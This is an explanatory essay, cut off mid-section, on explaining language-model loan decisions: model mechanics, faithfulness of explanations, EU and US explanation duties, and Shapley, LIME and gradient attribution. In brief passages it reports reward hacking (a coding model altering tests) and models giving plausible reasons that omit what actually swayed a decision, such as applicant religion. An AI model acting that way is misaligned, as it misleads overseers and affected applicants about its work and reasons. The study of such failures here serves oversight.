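# How far the behaviour of large language models can be explained for oversight and transparency requirements

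## What it means to explain a language model's output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies now build these models into work in finance, healthcare, education and law. Some of that work ends in a decision about a person. Somebody then usually wants to know why the decision was made, and laws and supervisors increasingly support requests for an explanation.

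MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could explain a diagnosis by listing the hand-written rules that had led to it. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so someone has to work out an explanation afterwards. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as simplified and possibly imprecise approximations of what goes on inside the model. Most of the difficulty lies in judging how good the approximation is, and for whom.

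### A loan application

Suppose a woman asks a European lender for 15,000 euros over five years. Her form shows take-home pay of 2,600 euros a month and existing repayments of 780 euros, or 30% of her pay. The new loan would add about 290 euros a month and raise that share to 41%. The form also shows that she was out of work for eleven months two years ago. She attaches a one-page letter, in informal English with a few mistakes, explaining that she spent those months looking after her father.

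The lender rents a language model from an outside developer. The model receives the form, the letter, a credit record that the lender's software fetches, and the lender's written instructions. It writes out some reasoning, recommends refusal and adds a reason for the file: her repayments would be too high for her income. A loan officer sees the recommendation and the reason, and makes the final decision.

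The case is invented. The reason in the file may well be the true one, but the officer can't tell by reading it.

### From text to a recommendation

Software first cuts the application into tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers that each recalculate them. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation and represents the model's internal state at that point.

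Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The layer computes three further lists from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query with the keys of the other tokens to score how relevant each one is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to blend the values. The activation at the words "those months" in the letter can thus take up the dates of the employment gap from the form. Other parts of the layer then process each position separately.

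The model's weights are the numbers that determine all these calculations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 40 layers and 552 billion weights in the main part of the model, which uses about 16 billion of those weights to produce each token.

After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, $z$. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

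$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

This last step can change a decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an experiment on mortgage applications, blocked every token except one for approval and one for denial. It took the higher-scoring token as the decision and the gap between the two scores as the model's confidence. By the formula above, a gap of 3 gives the favoured answer a probability of about 95%, and a gap of 0.1 gives it about 52%. If the gap were 0.1 in favour of denial, a lender who sampled would refuse the same woman about 52 times in a hundred and approve her the other 48, so chance would be part of the true explanation of her refusal. Always taking the higher score, as the experiment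 did, removes the chance, but the decision still depends on the same small gap.

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They draw hundreds or thousands of tokens in the process, and each token becomes input for the next draw, so small early differences can lead to a different ending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, lists inconsistent outputs on identical inputs among the current shortcomings of these systems.

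### Training without written rules

Nobody at the lender or the developer wrote a rule that causes this application to be refused. In pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, developers have the model predict each next token in enormous amounts of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek-AI's model was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but not yet much use as an assistant.

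Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a group of people, a second model that imitates their preferences, or a program that checks a sum or runs code. The score is based on results and rarely specifies how the model should reach them. It does not specify, for example, how much an eleven-month gap in employment should count.

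According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company's developers design "the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that Anthropic's developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do. Researchers can read some concepts from a model's activations, but a list of rules like MYCIN's is still not available for any large model.

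### What there is to explain

The question "Why did the model refuse?" can be about a single output, a lasting disposition of the model, or the whole system that contains the model. Good evidence about one of these may be worthless for another.

Researchers call an explanation local when it covers a single output, such as the recommendation for one applicant on one run. The woman might have been refused because of her repayments, the gap, something in the letter, or a combination of these that would be harmless in anyone else's application.

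A disposition is how the model tends to behave over many inputs. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for tendencies that models act on without mentioning them. They took synthetic loan applications, rewrote each one in two versions that differed in a single respect, and compared how often a model approved each version. Two of the seven models they tested, both from Google's Gemma 3 family, approved formally worded applications more often than informal ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. This is useful to a lender that receives written applications, but it doesn't show whether informal wording led to a particular applicant's refusal, and a complete explanation of that one refusal would not have revealed the tendency.

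Some dispositions need explaining more urgently than a tendency to write formal prose. Confabulation is producing fluent false statements presented as fact, including false accounts of the model's own reasons. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model alters the tests instead of repairing the program. Some models also behave as if they were pursuing a goal of their own, though something simpler than an internally represented goal may produce this behaviour.

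The whole system includes the model and everything around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A lender's system will also have business rules, blacklists and a loan officer. If the software fetched the credit record of another customer with the same name, the model's stated reason could accurately describe how it reached "refuse", but the refusal would still be a mistake, and no study of the model could uncover it. The explanation should also cover the officer's role, because explaining the model explains most of the decision if the officer signs nearly every recommendation, but not if the officer overrules a third of them.

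Systems that act in many steps are harder to explain. *From Features to Actions* (2026) contrasts a single prediction with the behaviour of an agent, a system that calls tools, observes the results and acts again. An agent's success or failure depends on the whole sequence of steps. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining the separate parts of such a system does not explain the whole. The explanations take different forms, such as attention weights and log entries, and each output feeds back as the next input, so a failure may come from the loop rather than from any one part. This argument seems too pessimistic for the loan case, which involves one fetched record and one recommendation, because a log of exactly what the model received would explain a lot. The argument is stronger for a system that writes to the applicant, requests documents and revises its recommendation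 over several days.

### Who is asking

The applicant never uses the model herself. Ziems and colleagues call people in her position indirect stakeholders and point out that designers easily overlook them. She wants to know what counted against her, whether it was correct, what she could change, and what she could object to, and the explanation has to be in everyday language.

Her question is also easy to answer wrongly. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model may use anything that correlates with missed payments, whether or not it causes them. Even if the model counted the eleven-month gap against her, that doesn't show that caring for her father made her a worse borrower.

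The loan officer must instead decide whether to follow this recommendation now, with other files waiting. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes such decision makers as buffers between an AI system's recommendations and the people affected, and adds that these decision makers need to understand their own legal liability. A summary of the case for refusal helps the officer little. It would help more to know that the credit record and the form disagree, or that the recommendation would change without the letter, because either is a reason not to follow the recommendation.

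An auditor or regulator mostly wants to know whether the lender's model treats similar applicants alike, whether the lender checked this, and whether someone else can repeat the check. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), an essay on explanation for different audiences, argues that regulators need structured records, such as logs of the model's inputs, rather than fluent text. These logs may not help the applicant or even her lawyer, who may lack the means to audit a system or interpret raw audit data.

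These interests can also conflict. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant who learns that an income above $3,000 would have brought approval. This gives her something to act on, but it also discloses the bank's threshold. They also note that detail which helps a developer can overwhelm an ordinary user, while a version simple enough for the user may not satisfy the rules. A lender that gives everyone the same explanation will probably serve at least one of these readers badly.

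### Convincing and true

All of them, however, need to know whether the explanation is true. The file gives high repayments as the reason, which is plausible because a human loan officer might well have written the same. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. An explanation can have either property to a greater or lesser degree.

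A model can give a plausible explanation for a decision without identifying what caused it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, two loan applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, treating the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same concern. It didn't mention religion in either case. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but the ratio can't account for the different decisions, because it was the same in both applications.

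One such pair might be due to chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. The model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The researchers acknowledge that the rewritten sentences may have carried other signals along with religion, which could also have affected the decisions.

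One could call the reasoning incomplete rather than false, since the debt ratio surely mattered too. Completeness is a separate property, the share of what influenced the output that the explanation covers. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller request. All of this is true, but the bank doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. No explanation of a model with hundreds of billions of weights can be strictly complete, so the practical test is whether what was left out would have changed the reader's mind.

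Stability is the last of these properties and the easiest to check. An explanation is stable if producing it again for the same decision and model gives the same result. Martens and colleagues describe a failure with SHAP, a widely used method that scores how much each input contributed, in which two runs with different random seeds can identify different inputs as important. Instability is a reason to doubt an explanation, but stability alone is little reason to trust one, because a model can give the same wrong reason every time.

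Agarwal and colleagues argue that training itself favours plausible explanations. Models learn from human writing, which is full of good-sounding reasons, and then from human raters, who can judge whether a reason sounds right but cannot see the computation behind it. Developers have since relied more on automatic checks of the final answer, which probably reduces the pressure to produce pleasing prose but does not by itself make the stated reasons faithful.

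Sun adds another property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they need to do. Suppose the woman believes the file, spends a year paying off her debts and applies again with a letter in the same informal English. If the letter was the deciding factor in the first recommendation, she may well get the same answer.

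## Working out what the law requires to be explained

Each legal duty to explain requires a particular body to answer to a particular reader, such as the applicant, the loan officer or a supervisor. The explanation may have to cover anything from one refusal to an entire system, and no law simply requires a lender to explain its language model. The EU's laws on personal data, consumer credit and AI matter most for the woman who asked for 15,000 euros.

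### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A company may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

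That list of safeguards does not include an explanation. Only recital 71 mentions one, and recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law but that create no rights of their own. Article 15(1)(h) separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

Legal scholars drew opposite conclusions from this. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that a company had to describe only how its system works in general. They noted that legislators had left the explanation out of Article 22, and that the phrase about logic also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what a company tells people about its processing before it makes any decision. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information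 and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a position close to the second view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The judges reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people respond to a decision and contest it, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons. They used recital 71 to support this reading.

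That settles whether the right exists. But the right covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, and the lender will say that its loan officer made this decision.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used much the same defence. It had given negative information about a woman to a company that then refused her a loan. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

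In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information.

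The judgment does not fit the invented loan case perfectly, because SCHUFA calculated a probability that another company used, whereas this lender both runs the model and makes the decision. But the judges' worry that companies could escape Article 22 by calling the decisive step preparatory applies well here. The judges did not set a percentage of recommendations that officers must follow before Article 22 applies. If the officer signs 98 of every 100 recommendations after a glance at the screen, the lender will struggle to argue that a human decided. It has a good argument if she reads the letters, rings applicants and overrules a third of the recommendations. The lender therefore needs to know how its officers handle recommendations before it can tell whether it owes a GDPR explanation.

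The same finding affects whether the lender may use the system this way, because Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions outside the three exceptions.

### The procedure actually applied

In the Austrian case, an operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

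An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the company had provided nothing further, and CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

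The expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice of the EU chose a different standard. The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the process does not excuse the company from explaining it.

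The words "actually applied" matter most when the system is a language model. They seem to require a faithful explanation, not merely a plausible one. The judges reasoned similarly about Dun & Bradstreet: if the real profiling differed from the equal weighting that the company described, the company had to explain the real profiling. But they had in mind a scoring procedure whose owner can look up the rules, which a lender with a language model cannot do.

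One way round this is to explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept such an explanation in CK's case. For the loan applicant, it might read: "With existing repayments of 500 euros instead of 780, the system would have recommended approval." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. A lender can look for one by editing the form and running the model again, although one run may not be enough when the model's answers vary. The judges gave this only as an example of what a national court could find sufficient for profiling like CK's, so a lender cannot be sure that such an explanation will be enough.

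A company that considers the information a trade secret must still submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests case by case. Austria had a rule that generally denied access to trade secrets, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow it. The lender therefore cannot refuse to answer just because the developer's model is confidential. It can hand over its instructions to the model, the inputs and the logs. The procedure works less well for the reasons inside the model, because neither the lender nor the developer has a written version of them to submit.

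These rules may change. A second part of the EU's digital reform would amend the GDPR, but Parliament was still considering the draft in August 2026 (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).

### A lower threshold for consumer credit

Credit law gives the applicant a more direct route. Under Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a consumer has rights whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The assessment does not have to be solely automated. The lender's model processed the applicant's form and letter, so she qualifies even if the officer considered the recommendation carefully.

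She can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), the lender must tell her of the refusal without delay. Where applicable, it must also tell her that the assessment used automated processing and how she can contest it.

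This explanation must cover the whole creditworthiness assessment, including the model, the credit record and whatever the officer did. The lender must also say what effect the automated part had, which it can hardly do without some idea of what the model responded to. No court has yet decided how much detail "logic" requires here, but courts will probably draw on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because the GDPR's wording is similar.

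An explanation may also show that the lender used information it should have left out. Article 18(3) bars lenders from basing the assessment on the special categories of data in the GDPR, which include health data. If the woman's letter describes her father's illness, giving that information to the model is a problem regardless of how the model weighed it.

The new rules apply from 20 November 2026, but they come from a directive, so each member state has to write them into its own law. Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 member states, including Austria and Germany, against which the European Commission opened proceedings for failing to report that they had fully done this. Austria has since passed a new consumer credit law, which the trade association Handelsverband describes in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Verbraucherzentrale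 NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* tells German consumers to expect new rules from the same day. Applicants in other countries need to check their own national law.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on systems with high-risk uses. Annex III lists many of these uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. A system used for this remains high-risk even if a loan officer is involved in the process. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski describes them, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and every high-risk system must have human oversight anyway.

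The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Three of the relevant articles bind the provider:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation with which authorities can assess whether the system complies.
- Article 13 requires a design that lets deployers interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
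- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse it.

These articles should help the loan officer and the supervisor. They give the applicant nothing she can demand for herself.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". A human can still have made the decision, so this right, unlike the GDPR's, does not depend on how much a human contributed. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and a lender could argue that the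 consumer credit directive already does.

All four articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed three of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms that these uses include creditworthiness assessment.

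The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and none of its exceptions covers Article 86. Formally, the right to an explanation was therefore not postponed.

Article 86 probably applies to almost nothing yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. But under Article 111(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date. So even if the applicant is right, a private lender using an existing system can argue that Article 86 does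 not bind it now.

The exemption could continue past December 2027 for a system whose design stays the same. That may be of little use to a lender that rents its language model, since developers often replace their models. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model in a loan system is a significant change, but it would be difficult to argue that it is not when the model makes the recommendation.

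Because this lender built a loan system around a general model, it is probably the provider of that high-risk system as well as its deployer. From December 2027, it would then have to provide the documentation and the interpretable design itself. Under the Omnibus, it must agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. If the supplier provided a complete AI system that the lender repurposed for loans, the supplier must also disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If the lender signs a standard contract without checking these terms, it may have to give explanations it cannot obtain.

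### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor generally must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she did not reach the qualifying score, or citing the lender's internal policy, is too vague.

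Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor should give the principal reasons, and more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. This resembles the European court's "actually applied" standard, but the American notice can be much less detailed. A creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be an acceptable reason without any mention of the eleven months.

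The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how this applies to complex algorithms. In its view, a model's complexity does not excuse a creditor from identifying its specific reasons, and ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough if that reason is inaccurate. Circulars are only guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a creditor should check the current standing of any circular it cites. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies even if a circular has been withdrawn.

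Two states have gone further, at least on paper. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would require a company to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to disclose how, and how much, an AI system contributed. This combines the American notice with something like Article 86. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then kept negotiating a narrower replacement, so anyone relying on the law has to check which text and starting date now apply.

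California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Consumers can then ask for the logic the technology used to process their information and for the outcome. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they would not cover this system if a loan officer with real authority understood its output and reviewed the file. California's privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, which will exclude many loan applications.

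### Duties to supervisors and duties on model developers

Canada approaches the subject through bank supervision. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published Guideline E-23 in 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks and insurers. The Office expects them to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models from outside suppliers, and to rate each model's risk, document the model, have it independently reviewed and monitor its performance. A bank would have trouble meeting these expectations if it could not say how its model behaves across thousands of applicants, but the guideline gives a refused applicant no right to ask about her own case.

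The companies that develop general-purpose models are even further from the applicant. Under the AI Act, they must document how they built and tested a model, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that these duties have applied since August 2025 and that the Commission published a code of practice for them in July 2025. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

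A developer could meet all of these duties without being able to explain a single answer its model gives. Its evidence covers the model in general (what went into it, how it performed on tests and what could go badly wrong), so no developer's report will contain the reason for refusing this woman. Some of the evidence is still useful to the lender. If the documentation warns that the model is sensitive to writing style, the lender knows to test for it.

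### Which explanation the lender owes

The table sets out the main duties. I have left Colorado out because its law is unsettled.

| Duty | Who owes whom | What the explanation covers | Start and main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Company to the person | The procedure actually applied to her data, and the result | In force, for solely automated decisions |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | The credit assessment, the logic of the automated part and its effect | 20 November 2026, through national law |
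| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably 2 December 2027 or later |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider to authorities | Whether the system complies | 2 December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and its overseers | How to interpret, use and override the output | 2 December 2027 for credit |
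| US Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | The specific principal reasons for refusal | In force |
| California's rules | Business to consumer | The logic and outcome of the automated decision | 1 January 2027, with exemptions for much financial data |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Bank or insurer to supervisor | The model's risks, design and performance | 1 May 2027 |
| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Developer to authorities and companies building on the model | The model's design, limits and, for the most capable, serious risks | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |

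Only a few of these duties require an explanation of what caused a particular output. The GDPR does when the decision is solely automated, and Regulation B does when the creditor's reasons came from the model. The consumer credit directive probably does too, because the lender must explain the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. California's rules come close to requiring this where they apply. The supervisory and developer duties concern the system or the model as a whole.

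Article 86 is the hardest to classify. Its first half requires only an explanation of the system's role, which the lender could give in two sentences: the model read the form, the letter and the credit record and recommended refusal, and an officer reviewed the recommendation and agreed. The second half requires the main elements of the decision, which is the lender's. If the officer worked through the figures herself and refused because repayments would take 41% of the woman's income, that is the main element, whatever happened inside the model. If she simply accepted the recommendation, it is difficult to see what the main elements could be other than the factors that led the model to recommend refusal.

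Suppose the lender refuses the woman in December 2026, in a country that has put the credit directive into national law. It must promptly tell her of the refusal and, if she asks, explain the assessment and the model's part in it. If the officer rarely departs from the model's output, the GDPR probably also requires the lender to explain the procedure it actually applied. Article 86 of the AI Act probably does not yet give her a right to an explanation.

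If high repayments led to the refusal, the file's one sentence about them may be enough, with some detail about the figures and the model's role. If the informal English in her letter changed the recommendation, the same sentence would misstate the procedure under the GDPR, and an American lender that sent it might omit a principal reason. The lender cannot tell which explanation it may send until it has tested what the model responded to.

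## Testing which parts of the input changed the output

A lender can learn a lot about what affected a model's output by changing part of the application, running the model again and comparing the results. This does not require the model's weights, so the lender can also test a model it rents. Many methods turn such comparisons into an input attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

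### Deleting and replacing parts of an application

The simplest test deletes one part of the input at a time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) defines a part's leave-one-out score as the model's result on the full input minus its result without that part. The result has to be a number, and for a loan decision the obvious choice is the probability of refusal. If deleting the woman's letter lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the letter scores 0.30.

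Leave-one-out can miss a decisive fact that appears twice. The eleven months out of work appear in both the form and the letter. If either mention is enough for a refusal, deleting only one doesn't change the output, so both score zero. The lender has to delete both together to see their effect.

Deletion can also produce an application that no real person would send, such as a form without an income line, and the model's output may change because the form is unusual. Replacing text instead of deleting it avoids some of this problem. The lender might rewrite the letter in formal English with the same facts, as Arcuschin and colleagues did across thousands of synthetic applications, and run both versions many times for this one applicant. The result would apply only to that particular rewrite.

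### Dividing the credit between two facts

Suppose the woman's credit record shows a missed payment and her form shows a short employment record. In this invented example, the probability that the model refuses her application is 0.30 with neither fact included, 0.50 with only the missed payment, 0.40 with only the short employment record, and 0.90 with both.

Leave-one-out gives the missed payment a score of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and the employment record a score of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. These scores add up to 0.90, but the two facts together raised the probability by only 0.60. The method counts part of the effect twice because each fact raises the probability more when the other is present.

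The Shapley value avoids this. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the facts correspond to the players, and the probability of refusal corresponds to the winnings. The calculation starts from the application with neither fact, adds the facts one at a time, and records how much each one raises the probability. It then averages each fact's increases over every possible order.

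The missed payment adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The employment record adds 0.10 or 0.40, which averages 0.25. The two values add up to 0.60, as they should. For any number of facts $n$, the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all facts, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out fact $i$, and $v(S)$ is the probability of refusal when the application contains only the facts in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

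The Shapley value is popular because it is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies these four conditions. The scores must add up to the total effect. Two facts that always contribute equally must get equal scores. A fact that never changes anything must get zero. If two effects are added together, each fact's score for the combined effect must be the sum of its scores for the two.

### The text that stands in for a missing fact

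None of these conditions specifies what the application should contain when a fact is missing. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that read both images and text, uses the term "imputer" for the component that removes parts of the input. The choice of imputer can affect which fact ranks highest.

Suppose the lender got the numbers above by deleting lines. It now repeats the calculation with replacement text. Where the short employment record is missing, the form says "six years with the same employer", and where the missed payment is missing, the credit record says "payment history unavailable". The employment text makes refusal less likely and the payment text makes it more likely. These numbers are invented too:

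| Facts in the application | Probability of refusal, lines deleted | Probability of refusal, lines replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Missed payment only | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Short employment record only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Shapley value of the missed payment** | **0.35** | **0.175** |
| **Shapley value of the employment record** | **0.25** | **0.425** |

The applicant, the model and the recommendation are the same in both columns, but the ranking reverses because each column compares her with a different imaginary applicant. Both columns are correct. A lender that prefers to cite missed payments rather than employment could choose replacement text that ranks missed payments higher, so anyone who relies on such scores should ask to see that text.

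### Approximating the scores

Testing two facts takes four versions of the application, and the number doubles with every fact added. Testing ten facts takes 1,024 versions and testing 21 takes more than two million, so in practice lenders have to approximate.

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, used SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model predictions, to explain predictions about loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. Each loan had 21 items of information. They tried four random orders of these items instead of every possible order, and filled in missing values from five typical borrower profiles. This took about 440 model runs per loan. They explained predictions for 250 loans from each of three small open language models and from LightGBM, a conventional prediction program built from decision trees.

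The language models and LightGBM relied on many of the same items but weighted them differently. For LightGBM, the loan's sub-grade had an average importance of 0.062 and its grade 0.013, while for Google's Gemma-2-9B the sub-grade had 0.046 and the grade 0.079. This difference may mean less than it seems to, because a sub-grade such as B3 already contains the grade B, and there is no natural way to divide the importance between them. Replacing one without the other can also create an impossible loan, such as one with grade A and sub-grade C4.

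LIME, an older method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it works for text. The program deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered version, and gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. It then looks for a formula $g$ that adds up a score for each word present and makes this error small:

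$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered version, $f(z)$ is the model's probability, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight based on how close $z$ is to the original text $x$. The user also limits how many words can have a score, to keep the result readable.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program correctly sorted 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that it had relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" to classify one post, though these have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Attribution is most useful for finding problems like this, because a person who sees the words knows at once that something is wrong.

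A formula that only adds up scores cannot represent the extra effect that parts of the input have in combination. In the example with deleted lines, the missed payment adds 0.20 on its own and the employment record adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60. LIME has to spread the extra 0.30 over the separate scores or leave it out. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered versions and showing the user the result, without which the scores are hard to trust.

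### Using gradients when the weights are available

A developer with access to the weights can calculate a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. One extra pass through the model gives the gradients for all the tokens, so this takes far less computation than hundreds of runs.

Slightly changing the numbers that represent a token usually produces something that corresponds to no word at all. The gradient can also be close to zero where a larger change would matter. Integrated Gradients deals with the second problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the real input $x$:

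$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

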